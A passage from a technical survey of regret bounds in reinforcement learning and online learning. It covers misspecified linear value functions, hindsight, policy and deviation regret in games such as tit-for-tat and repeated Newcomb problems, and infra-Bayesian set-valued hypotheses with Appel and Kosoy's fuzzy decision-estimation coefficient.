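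*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that theorists understand misfit much less well in reinforcement learning than in prediction. One of the few results it cites is from *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020). That paper's agent acts in episodes of τ steps. It describes each state-action pair by $d$ features and estimates the pair's value, the reward it can expect from there to the end of the episode, as a linear function of those features. It works backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, it adds the immediate reward to the best estimated value at the next step, then fits a linear function to the result.

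The inherent Bellman error, ε, is the largest error that the best linear fit can leave in one of these calculations, whatever linear function the agent uses for the next step. If values lie between −1 and 1, total regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order

$$\tau d\sqrt N+\tau\sqrt d\,\varepsilon N,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

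With 100 features and one-step episodes, a misfit of 0.01 adds about 0.1 to the bound on average regret, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learning term falls to the same level after a million episodes, so further learning can reduce the total by less than half. A misfit of 0.1 makes the bound vacuous, as does a misfit of 0.01 when episodes have ten steps.

The agent also has to know ε, and before each episode it has to solve a planning problem that has no known efficient solution in general. When episodes last only one step, the algorithm is a small modification of a standard bandit method and runs efficiently.

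### Why misfit is amplified

Lower bounds show that the factor $\sqrt d$ is not just an accident of the proof. Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang (2019), in *Is a good representation sufficient for sample-efficient reinforcement learning?*, prove that an agent may need exponentially many trials even if a linear function approximates all the values it needs quite well. This can happen once the approximation error exceeds about $1/\sqrt d$. For one-step episodes, the penalty in Zanette and colleagues' bound makes the bound vacuous at about the same error.

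Even when a linear function fits every reward to within a small error ε, the agent may have to try actions one by one to find the best. Suppose one action pays 1 and all the others pay nothing. Each action's features form a vector of length 1, and the vectors of any two actions are nearly at right angles, with an inner product between −ε and ε. A linear function whose weights are the winning action's vector equals 1 for that action and is within ε of zero for every other, so it fits every reward to within ε. But the agent doesn't know which vector to use and, as with the password, each failed trial rules out only one possibility. With 10,000 features and an ε of 0.1, there is room for at least 70 billion such actions.

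Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reply that the features in this kind of example are uninformative, even though they allow a good approximation. If the approximation is accurate enough, the agent can find the rewarding action efficiently. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, study the case below the threshold. As Zanette and colleagues report, an agent can learn efficiently there if it accepts a loss of about $\sqrt d$ times the misfit. For bandits with a fixed set of actions, it doesn't need to know the size of the misfit. *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) proves a lower bound with the same factor for MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are only approximately linear.

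These lower bounds assume that the errors fall in the worst possible places. Zanette and colleagues expect algorithms to do better on less pathological problems. That seems plausible, but a guarantee for such problems would need an assumption about where the errors fall. An agent with the wrong model may be unable to check that assumption.

### A simple agent in a complex environment

In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) don't require the agent to have a model of the environment. The environment can be arbitrarily complex and may depend on the entire history. The agent keeps only a summary of that history, with $S$ possible values, and updates it by a fixed rule after each step. For each value of the summary and each of the agent's $A$ actions, it stores an estimate of future reward. It starts with high estimates, then adjusts them and plans further ahead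 as it gathers more data.

Dong and colleagues give the example of a service station that handles one customer at a time. Each customer pays a dollar on arrival. Fast service costs 50 cents per step and always takes one step, while slow service is free but often takes longer. The summary records only whether a customer is present, but customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had to wait a long time. Two simpler agents that adjust their policy cautiously never move away from slow service. Their agent eventually learns that fast service brings in more customers, even though the summary doesn't track reputation.

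The distortion, Δ, measures how much the best achievable discounted reward can differ between two histories that have the same summary, when the agent takes the same action after each. It is the largest such difference over all summaries, actions and sufficiently long planning horizons. In the long run, the agent's average regret against the best policy of any kind is at most 4Δ, provided that the best policy that uses only the summary has a finite averaging time $m$, which measures how long its average reward takes to settle. In some environments, every policy that uses only the summary has an average regret of at least Δ, so the agent's guarantee is within a factor of four of the best possible.

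When the distortion is zero, total regret is at most of order

$$(\sqrt{SA}+m)\,T^{4/5}+SA\,T^{1/5}+m^5,$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The number of states in the environment doesn't appear, so unlike the UCRL2 bound, this one can apply to an environment with $2^{100}$ states or infinitely many. But learning may be slow. With two summaries, two actions and an averaging time of 10 steps, the first term falls to 0.1 per step only after about 25 billion steps.

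The bound is also informative only if the distortion Δ is very small. Dong and colleagues add up discounted rewards without multiplying by 1−γ, so a difference of 1 in value equals the maximum reward from one step. The bound of 4Δ is therefore vacuous if Δ is 0.25 or more, and the summary must predict the agent's total discounted future reward to within a quarter of one step's maximum reward. In the service station, suppose a bad reputation costs the agent the profit from one customer before it recovers. That profit is 50 cents with fast service, so the bound on average regret is at least two dollars per step, although the best policy earns only 50 cents per step. The agent's success in this example is evidence that it can do much better than its guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't explain why.

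## Choosing the comparison when the environment reacts to the agent

An agent can have a regret bound without any model of its environment if the benchmark is simpler than the best policy. The usual benchmark is the best single action in hindsight. Suppose the agent chooses among $k$ actions at each of $T$ steps, and action $a$ would earn $r_t(a)$ at step $t$. These rewards can be any numbers between 0 and 1, in any order. If $a_t$ is the action the agent takes, its hindsight regret, or external regret, is

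$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a)-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_t).$$

There is no hypothesis class here, so the true environment can't lie outside it.

Always taking the action with the best record so far does not keep this regret low. Suppose an agent guesses coin flips this way, choosing heads when the two records are tied. If the flips alternate, starting with tails, every guess is wrong, although always guessing heads would have been right half the time.

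The exponential-weights algorithm avoids this by randomising. At step $t$, it takes action $a$ with probability

$$p_t(a)=\frac{e^{\eta G_{t-1}(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta G_{t-1}(b)}},$$

where $G_{t-1}(a)$ is the total that $a$ would have earned so far, and η > 0 sets how strongly the algorithm favours high totals. In the coin example the two totals never differ by more than 1, so with a small η the agent guesses each side about half the time.

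The proof of its regret bound uses the quantity $\ln\sum_a e^{\eta G_t(a)}$. It starts at $\ln k$, and after $T$ steps it is at least $\eta$ times the best action's total reward. Each step raises it by at most $\eta$ times the agent's expected reward, plus $\eta^2/8$. The hindsight regret is therefore at most $\ln k/\eta+\eta T/8$, and setting $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln k/T}$ makes this $\sqrt{\tfrac12T\ln k}$. With two actions and 10,000 steps, the regret is at most 59 for any sequence of rewards.

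The algorithm requires the reward that every action would have earned. The EXP3 variant uses only the reward of the action it chose, and estimates the rest by dividing each reward by the probability of choosing the action that earned it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, quote a regret bound of $\sqrt{7Tk\ln k}$ for EXP3, or about 312 in the same example.

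A fixed action can be a poor benchmark. The coin-guessing agent from the last section gets the first third of every doubling run wrong, yet it has almost no hindsight regret because no fixed guess does better. One remedy is to let the algorithm choose among strategies, such as "repeat the previous result", instead of single guesses. The first bound depends on $k$ only through its logarithm, so comparing the agent with 1,000 strategies instead of two guesses raises the bound from 59 to 186.

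### Tit-for-tat

Hindsight regret is harder to interpret when the environment responds to the agent's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent plays many rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move.

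An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Cooperating against the same opponent moves would have earned less in every round, so the agent has no hindsight regret. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 a round. Its opponent always cooperated too, and defecting against those moves would have earned 5 a round, so the agent's hindsight regret is 2 a round.

Any agent with low hindsight regret ends up like the defector. Compared with always defecting, each round of cooperation adds 2 to hindsight regret if tit-for-tat cooperates in that round, and 1 if it defects. So an agent whose average hindsight regret goes to zero must defect in almost every round, and earns about 1 a round. The exponential-weights algorithm guarantees this result.

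The benchmark describes an impossible situation. Arora and colleagues note that it has the opponent react to the agent's original moves while the agent plays different ones. They point out that an agent can achieve low hindsight regret by making the alternatives look bad, for instance by repeating an action that provokes the opponent into giving no reward for any action.

They propose policy regret instead, which reruns the opponent's reactions. Let $r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)$ be the reward at step $t$ after the agent has taken the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. Policy regret is

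$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a,\ldots,a)-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t).$$

Hindsight regret has $r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},a)$ in the first sum, which changes only the latest action. If the opponent ignores the agent's past actions, the two are equal. Against tit-for-tat, they give opposite verdicts:

| Agent's play | Average payoff | Hindsight regret per round | Policy regret per round |
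|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Alternate | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low hindsight regret. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with low policy regret must have high hindsight regret, because low policy regret requires earning nearly 3 a round and an agent with low hindsight regret earns about 1.

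Policy regret is close to the regret defined in the first section. An opponent that follows a fixed rule is an environment, and policy regret compares the agent with the best constant action in that environment rather than with the best policy.

Policy regret therefore has the same difficulty with traps. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory. For any agent, there is some action that it chooses first with probability $p>0$. The opponent gives a reward of 1 in the first round. In every later round, it gives 0 if the agent chose that action first, and 1 otherwise. The agent's policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$, since always playing a different action would have received 1 in every round. This is the two-door problem again, yet the agent's hindsight regret is zero, because its action in a given round never affects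 the reward in that round.

An opponent can also exploit a particular algorithm. Suppose the opponent simulates EXP3 and gives each action a reward of 1 minus the probability that EXP3 would choose it. With two actions, EXP3 settles near equal probabilities and earns about 1/2 per round, while an agent that always chose the same action, whichever it was, would earn nearly 1.

Low policy regret is possible if the opponent's reaction depends only on the agent's last $m$ actions, besides the current one. For tit-for-tat, $m$ is 1. Arora and colleagues have the agent repeat each action for a batch of τ rounds, then give an ordinary algorithm the batch's average reward as if it were a single round. Only the first $m$ rounds of a batch still reflect earlier choices. If the ordinary algorithm has hindsight regret of at most $R(n)$ over $n$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

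$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Longer batches reduce the lingering effects but leave fewer batches to learn from. With EXP3, the best batch length is of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

If the agent repeats each action for 20 rounds at a time against tit-for-tat, cooperating earns an average reward of at least 2.85 per round and defecting at most 1.2, so the agent can tell that cooperating is better. After about 78,000 rounds, the bound guarantees an average of about 2.5. Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a better rate was possible. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, report that Dekel and co-authors settled the question in 2014 by proving a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$.

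### Opponents in larger environments

In a Markov game, an opponent also acts, and the next state and reward depend on both players' actions. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study games that restart after every episode of $H$ steps. The agent sees states and rewards but not the opponent's actions. They prove that, over $K$ episodes, hindsight regret against the best fixed policy can be at least of order

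$$\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},\,K\}.$$

One hard case is a kind of combination lock. At each step, the agent is in one of two rooms and presses one of two buttons. One room is on the path to a high reward, and a single wrong press takes the agent off the path for the rest of the episode. The combination never changes, but in each episode the opponent decides at random which room is on the path. The agent can't tell from the room it enters whether its last press was right, so it can only try whole combinations. For 40 steps, there are about a trillion of them. If the same rooms were on the path in every episode, the lock would be an MDP with about 80 states, and the agent could find the path by mapping where each button leads.

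*On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (2022) explains why an opponent makes learning much harder in MDPs but not in bandits. The difficulty depends on the decision-estimation coefficient of the original class of environments enlarged to include all their mixtures. If the opponent draws a bandit at random in each round, the agent in effect faces another bandit with averaged payouts. But if it draws an MDP at random in each episode, the agent doesn't know which MDP it is in, and the mixture is generally not a small MDP.

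*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) proves exponential lower bounds on regret even when the agent sees the opponent's actions and the opponent only picks at random from $H$ simple policies. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, regret of order $\sqrt K$ is possible when the benchmark policies depend only on the current state and step, or when the opponent uses few different policies. But even when the opponent reveals its policies, uses few of them, and the game is known, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a comparable bound unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms.

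When neither condition holds, the lower bound is exponential again, but the example makes the benchmark look unreasonable. Both players choose 0 or 1 at each of 41 steps, and the agent earns 1 if its final choice matches the opponent's. The opponent makes every choice at random, so any agent earns 1/2 per episode on average. There are about a trillion possible openings of 40 moves, so in a million episodes the opponent will hardly ever repeat one. Some policy therefore maps each opening that occurred to the final move that followed it, and earns nearly 1 per episode in hindsight. The agent's regret is almost 1/2 per episode because the benchmark policy is chosen after the opponent's random moves are known.

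One response is to compare the agent with a weaker benchmark, the most it could guarantee against any opponent. Tian and colleagues do this and achieve regret of order $K^{2/3}$. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) avoids the exponential lower bound in a similar way, with a maximin benchmark that the next section describes. Such a benchmark can be low. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. The most a player can guarantee is to break even, by choosing at random, but always playing paper would win half the games and draw the rest.

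The difficulty also remains with policy regret. Nguyen-Tang and Arora let the opponent see the agent's policy for each episode and respond to it. Even if the opponent always responds to the same policy in the same way, the agent may have to try nearly every policy, because the response to one may give no information about the response to another. With five steps, ten states and two actions, there are about $10^{15}$ deterministic policies.

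Nguyen-Tang and Arora get regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes by assuming that the opponent is consistent, meaning that its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the agent's policy does there. Under this assumption, the agent in the same example has only 100 responses to learn. They consider the assumption natural for a self-interested opponent, but it excludes one that punishes cheating in one situation by refusing to cooperate in another, as people often do.

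### Judging an agent by changes to its own play

Morrill's *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (2022) defends hindsight regret as a standard of rationality for an agent whose world keeps changing. Such an agent may have no optimal policy to find, but it can still check whether some systematic change to its past play, which Morrill calls a deviation, would have earned more reward. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its average regret for not having made each of them goes to zero.

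An agent's regret depends on which deviations are considered. An external deviation replaces everything the agent did with one fixed action, which gives ordinary hindsight regret. An internal deviation replaces one action with another every time the agent took the first. Suppose an agent takes A on odd days and B on even days. On odd days the reward is 1 for A and 0 for the other actions. On even days it is 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. The agent averages 0.75 and no fixed action averages more than 0.5, so the agent has no external regret. But it would have averaged 1 if it had taken C every time it took B, so its internal regret is 0.25 a day.

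In an unchanging environment, an agent that is hindsight rational for external deviations earns as much in the long run as the best fixed strategy. Morrill also shows that it can cope with change better than an agent that only improves step by step. In one experiment, a player gains 1 for matching an opponent's coin and loses 1 otherwise. The player also has a third option, which always loses 1. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so always choosing tails averages 0.2 per round. As the number of rounds grows, a standard policy-gradient method averages about −0.15, even with its step size tuned to this problem. The method changes its preference for an action in proportion to how often it takes that action, so it is slow to return to one it has abandoned. The exponential-weights algorithm doesn't have this delay, and adding the third option hardly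 affects it.

If all players are hindsight rational, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by being the only one to make an allowed deviation. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection, so two such agents end up with 1 each per round, although mutual cooperation would give them 3 each.

Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, want to judge agents that never stop learning by a version of this standard. An agent that lives only once can't rerun its life from the start, so they begin the comparison afresh at every step. For a deviation φ, the deviation regret is

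$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid\varphi,h_{t-1}]-\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid\text{agent},h_{t-1}]\Bigr),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the agent's actual history up to that point and $G_t$ is the discounted reward over a stretch of steps from $t$ on. The environment can react to the deviation within that stretch, but the past stays as it was.

For a patient agent playing against tit-for-tat, deviation regret reverses hindsight regret's ranking of cooperation and defection. With γ = 0.9 and a long stretch, a permanent defector gets a discounted average of 1. If it switched to cooperation, it would get 0 once and then 3 a round, which averages 2.7. Its deviation regret is therefore 1.7. A permanent cooperator would lose by switching to defection.

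Against an opponent that never forgives a defection, the permanent defector can do no better after the first round than keep defecting. Its deviation regret therefore goes to zero, while its policy regret stays at 2 a round. Like the shortfalls in the section on learnability, deviation regret does not count damage that the agent can no longer undo.

Elelimy and colleagues accept this. In their example, an agent starts in a state where staying gives a reward of 2 per step, then moves to another where staying gives 1. Any move between the two gives −10. Going back is worthwhile only if γ exceeds 11/12, so at γ = 0.5 the agent should stay where it is, and they see no point in comparing it forever with an agent that never left. They also reject the objection that regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts. They think regret measures how much the agent would have preferred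 the deviation in the situations it actually met.

Deviation regret can't rank agents. Suppose an agent's first, uninformed choice leads either to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock, or to endless games of Go against a strong player. An agent playing rock-paper-scissors may have less regret than one playing Go without being the better learner.

Deviation regret can show that an agent has stopped adapting. Elelimy and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train agents on a simulated swimmer that never restarted. All ten agents had lost the ability to learn by about 20 million steps. Policies saved earlier in training almost always did better than the agents when continuing from the same histories, so the agents had positive deviation regret and could have represented a better policy.

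An agent can estimate its deviation regret from its own experience, but the proof requires the agent to take every action with at least some fixed probability at every step. In an environment with traps, such an agent would eventually fall into one.

### Newcomb's problem, repeated

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. A clear box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds \$1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, recommends taking both, because the contents are already settled.

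Suppose Newcomb's problem is repeated and the predictor is always right. Taking one box pays \$1 million every time, and taking both pays \$1,000. A learner faces a two-armed bandit and learns to take one box. AIXI does the same if its experience includes both choices, even though it seems to follow causal decision theory. In the hypotheses that fit its history, taking one box makes the money appear. These hypotheses predict the rewards correctly but misdescribe the physical causes.

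In the same game, an agent that runs EXP3 on the payoffs it actually receives learns to take one box, but an agent can also learn to take both. Suppose the agent looks into both boxes after each round and calculates what each choice would have paid with those contents. Taking both always comes out \$1,000 ahead, so if the agent runs the exponential-weights algorithm on these numbers, it learns to take both boxes and earns \$1,000 a round.

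The two learners disagree about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. A single round can't settle this, because the agent makes only one choice in it, so the answer used to calculate regret has to come from its definition. Hindsight regret with the contents held fixed favours taking both boxes. The regret defined in the first section favours taking one, because the definition of an environment doesn't specify whether the action causes the observation or a predictor foresaw the action. If the predictor merely expects the agent to repeat its last choice, the game has the same structure as tit-for-tat, and policy regret favours taking one box.

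Suppose the predictor can't foresee the agent's random choices but knows their probabilities, and fills the opaque box with the same probability that the agent takes it alone. The contents then depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions, so the predictor is not an environment in the sense used so far. In any given round, the contents are independent of what the agent happens to choose, so taking both boxes pays \$1,000 more on average. EXP3 therefore learns, over many millions of rounds, to take both boxes almost every time. It then earns little more than \$1,000 a round, while an agent certain to take only the opaque box would get \$1 million.

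## Regret for hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

An agent that can't model its whole world may still know some reliable facts about it. A set-valued hypothesis specifies only those facts. For each action, it allows a convex set of outcome distributions, so any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed. It assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set. This is the basic idea of infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020.

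Suppose a bird visits one of two feeders each day and finds seeds, fruit or nothing. Either kind of food gives a reward of 1. Under one hypothesis, the first feeder is empty with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and the second feeder is as likely to hold seeds as fruit. The hypothesis puts no limit on how often the second feeder is empty. The true probabilities may change from day to day and may depend on what the bird has done.

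The theory values an action by the worst distribution that the hypothesis allows, as if an opponent chose the distribution. The first feeder is worth 0.7, and the second is worth 0 because it might always be empty. The bird can guarantee itself 0.7 a day, which is the maximin value of the hypothesis.

In symbols, a hypothesis $M$ gives each action $a$ a set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes $o$. The guaranteed reward of an action and the maximin value of the hypothesis are

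$$g_M(a)=\min_{q\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim q}[r(a,o)],\qquad V(M)=\max_a g_M(a).$$

An environment μ is consistent with $M$ if, after every history, the outcome distribution for each action $a$ lies in $M(a)$. The regret of a policy π over $T$ steps is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,M)=\max_{\mu\text{ consistent with }M}\Bigl(T\,V(M)-\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Bigr).$$

If every set contains one distribution, the hypothesis is an ordinary bandit and this definition gives ordinary regret. Kosoy (2024) introduced the definition for bandits in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* and proved the first bounds. A bird that always visits the second feeder has a regret of 0.7 a day under the hypothesis. This is true even if the feeder happens to be full every day, because the regret covers every environment the hypothesis allows.

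### Learning which hypotheses are true

This criterion differs from the maximin rule in an earlier section, under which an agent never tries a risky action, because it takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and requires low regret under every one. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky action gives at least 0.9 on average under one hypothesis and at least 0.1 under another. An agent that maximised its guaranteed reward over both hypotheses would always take the safe action. An agent with low regret under both has to try the risky action, because it must get nearly 0.9 per step whenever the first hypothesis is true.

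Several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose that under one hypothesis the first feeder is empty at most 30% of the time, under another the second feeder is empty at most 20% of the time, and both are correct. A bird with low regret under each must collect nearly 0.8 a day. In general, as Appel and Kosoy note, the agent must do at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

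*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that every class of set-valued bandits is learnable. The standard bandit method, which favours the action with the best average so far, still works, even though the opponent knows the agent's policy and might be generous for a while to mislead it. If the agent is a bird choosing between feeders, and the first feeder guarantees an expected reward of 0.7, that feeder's average over many visits will be at least about 0.7 whatever the opponent does. The bird leaves it only for a feeder with a better record and comes back when that record gets worse, so the opponent can lure the bird away only by feeding it at least as well.

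The same source reports a theorem by Kosoy that a class of hypotheses with finitely many hidden states is learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever the opponent does. Traps remain a problem because every ordinary environment, including the two with the doors, is also a set-valued hypothesis.

An action in this framework can also be a whole policy, so the framework can handle the predictor that knows the agent's probabilities but not its random choices. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) programmed an agent that compares policies this way. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds \$1 and the opaque box holds \$10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, making one-boxing more likely by $x$ raises the expected contents of the opaque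 box by $10(2\alpha-1)x$ dollars and loses an expected $x$ dollars from the clear box. The agent therefore takes one box whenever α is above 0.55. It knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment involves no learning.

### Robust planning around a known model

Engineers already use set-valued models called robust MDPs, in which each state and action has a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. Most research on learning in robust MDPs assumes that each set is a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance of a central one. It also assumes that the agent trains in the MDP made up of the central distributions. These assumptions suit a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a real building that differs slightly from the simulated one.

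Such a robot needs an accurate simulator that belongs to its hypothesis class. Appel and Kosoy instead study an agent that learns from the real environment while the opponent is already choosing. The agent doesn't know the sets in advance, and they can have any convex shape. One of their examples is a household robot that can learn fixed probabilities for how objects move but only ranges for what people do. People may also change their behaviour in response to the robot.

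The hypothesis class must still contain a true hypothesis, but this requirement is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability. For example, the hypothesis that allows every outcome is always true, though it guarantees very little.

### The fuzzy coefficient

Appel and Kosoy adapt the decision-estimation coefficient to find out how fast an agent can learn such a class. The coefficient measures how much regret an agent must incur when its observations cannot reveal that its current estimate is wrong. Adapting it requires a new way to measure the distance between an estimate and a hypothesis.

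Suppose the bird estimates that the first feeder is empty with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and a hypothesis allows anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Whatever the bird expects to see, the hypothesis allows it, so no observation that fits the estimate can count against the hypothesis. The reverse isn't true, since a feeder that is empty 30% of the time fits the hypothesis but not the estimate. Appel and Kosoy therefore use an asymmetric distance. For two sets of distributions Ψ and Φ, it is

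$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{q\in\Psi}\min_{q'\in\Phi}D(q,q'),$$

where $D$ on the right is the Hellinger distance between two distributions. The distance is zero if Ψ lies inside Φ. If we simply used the difference in probability for $D$, the distance from the bird's estimate to the hypothesis would be 0, and the distance back would be 0.1.

Let $\bar M$ be the agent's estimate. The agent chooses a distribution $p$ over actions, and an opponent then gives each hypothesis $M$ a weight $w(M)$, with a total weight of at most 1. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient is

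$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\bar M)=\min_p\max_w\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\sum_M w(M)\bigl[V(M)-g_{\bar M}(a)\bigr],$$

where the weights must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\sum_M w(M)\,D^2\bigl(\bar M(a)\to M(a)\bigr)\le\varepsilon^2.$$

The opponent looks for hypotheses that guarantee much more than the agent expects to earn, but the limit ε² restricts it to ones that the agent's observations would hardly distinguish from the estimate. The coefficient is called fuzzy because the limit isn't a sharp cut-off. If a hypothesis has an expected squared distance of 2ε², the opponent can still give it a weight of 1/2, so half its regret counts. Appel and Kosoy could not prove any guarantee for hypotheses just beyond a sharp cut-off.

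The formula takes the expected reward from the estimate, not from the hypothesis. Regret compares the agent's reward with what the hypothesis guarantees in the worst case, but the agent's actual reward may be higher than that. The agent doesn't know the true environment, so the formula uses the estimate in place of the true environment.

For a compact class, the fuzzy coefficient is related to the version with a penalty λ by

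$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon=\min_{\lambda>0}\bigl(\max\{\mathrm{dec}_\lambda,0\}+\lambda\varepsilon^2\bigr).$$

For an ordinary bandit with $k$ actions, $\mathrm{dec}_\lambda$ is of order $k/\lambda$. The minimum is then at about $\lambda = \sqrt k/\varepsilon$, so the fuzzy coefficient is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt k$.

The decision algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. An estimator uses the history to predict the outcomes of each action.
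2. The agent solves the game above for that estimate and the hypotheses it hasn't yet discarded.
3. It draws an action from the solution $p$ and observes the outcome.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose total squared distance from the estimates so far exceeds a limit β.

The limit β is chosen so that a true hypothesis stays below it with probability at least 1−δ. Let α be a similar limit on the total amount by which the estimator overpredicts the agent's reward. With $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$, Appel and Kosoy prove that the agent's regret under every hypothesis in the class is at most

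$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon$ is now the largest value over all estimates. For a bandit, the first term is of order $\sqrt{k\beta T}$, which is the familiar square-root rate multiplied by a factor for the difficulty of estimation.

### An estimator run as a betting market

When hypotheses are set-valued, an estimator can be close to a true hypothesis and still overpredict rewards substantially, which can't happen with ordinary hypotheses. For example, suppose a true hypothesis is that an action's reward is at least 0.7. If the reward is always 0.8 and the estimator always predicts 0.9, the prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so its distance from the hypothesis is zero, but it is 0.1 too high at every step.

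Appel and Kosoy solve this with an estimator that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, who bets against the market's prediction when it falls outside the set that the hypothesis allows. A pessimist bettor always bets that the reward will be lower than the market predicts. A third kind of bettor, with a little wealth on a uniform distribution, only prevents division by zero. The estimator sets the market's prediction so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens.

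To do this, it minimises a weighted sum in which each bettor's share of the wealth is the weight. For a hypothesis, the term is twice the squared distance from the prediction to the allowed set. For the pessimist, it is the predicted reward multiplied by a small number η, which is about $\sqrt{\ln2/T}$. After each step, the pessimist's wealth is multiplied by

$$1+\eta\,(\text{predicted reward}-\text{actual reward}).$$

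If the market kept predicting 0.9 for an action that paid 0.8, then with $T$ = 10,000 the pessimist's wealth would double in about 830 steps. The pessimist starts with about half of the total wealth, so it would soon own more than the total, which is impossible. The market must therefore lower its prediction. In the same way, the bettor for a true hypothesis tends to profit whenever the market's predictions are far from what that hypothesis allows, so the total error can't be large.

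With $m$ hypotheses, each of their bettors starts with about $1/(2m)$ of the wealth. The limits are

$$\beta=\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},\qquad \alpha=\sqrt T\,\Bigl(2\sqrt{\ln2}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Bigr).$$

For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, β is about 12, however long the agent runs. After 10,000 steps, α is about 470, or 0.047 per step. The bound on inaccuracy is close to the one for ordinary Bayesian updating, so allowing sets makes the estimator only slightly less accurate.

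For an infinite class of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy choose finitely many so that every member of the class is close to one of them, then widen the allowed sets of the chosen ones to include everything nearby. The market uses the widened hypotheses, at least one of which is true if any member of the class is. Ordinary hypotheses can't be widened this way, because each one allows only a single distribution per action.

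### How tight the bounds are

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, but it is weaker than the one for ordinary hypotheses. The table compares the two bounds for three rates at which the coefficient might shrink with ε, leaving out logarithms and the estimation term.

| Fuzzy coefficient | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | none from this theorem |
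| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

If the constants are 1, the average regret in the second row after a million steps could be as low as 0.001 or as high as about 0.03. The bounds determine whether a class is learnable at a power-law rate, though not the exact rate. A class is learnable at such a rate if some algorithm has worst-case regret of order $T^p$ with $p$ below 1. The decision algorithm achieves this if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and there is an estimator whose total errors α and β grow at most as fast as $T^q$ for some $q$ below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm achieves it.

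A class that fails this test might still be learnable in the sense used so far, which doesn't require average regret to fall at any particular rate. For example, average regret that falls like $1/\ln T$ goes to zero, but more slowly than any negative power of $T$.

### Rates for linear bandits and robust MDPs

In a robust linear bandit, an unknown vector with $d$ coordinates determines a set of linear equations for each action, and the hypothesis allows every outcome distribution that satisfies them. For instance, the equations might fix the probability of one event and leave everything else open. Kosoy's 2024 algorithm has regret of order

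$$d^2\Bigl(1+\frac1s\Bigr)\kappa\sqrt{wT},$$

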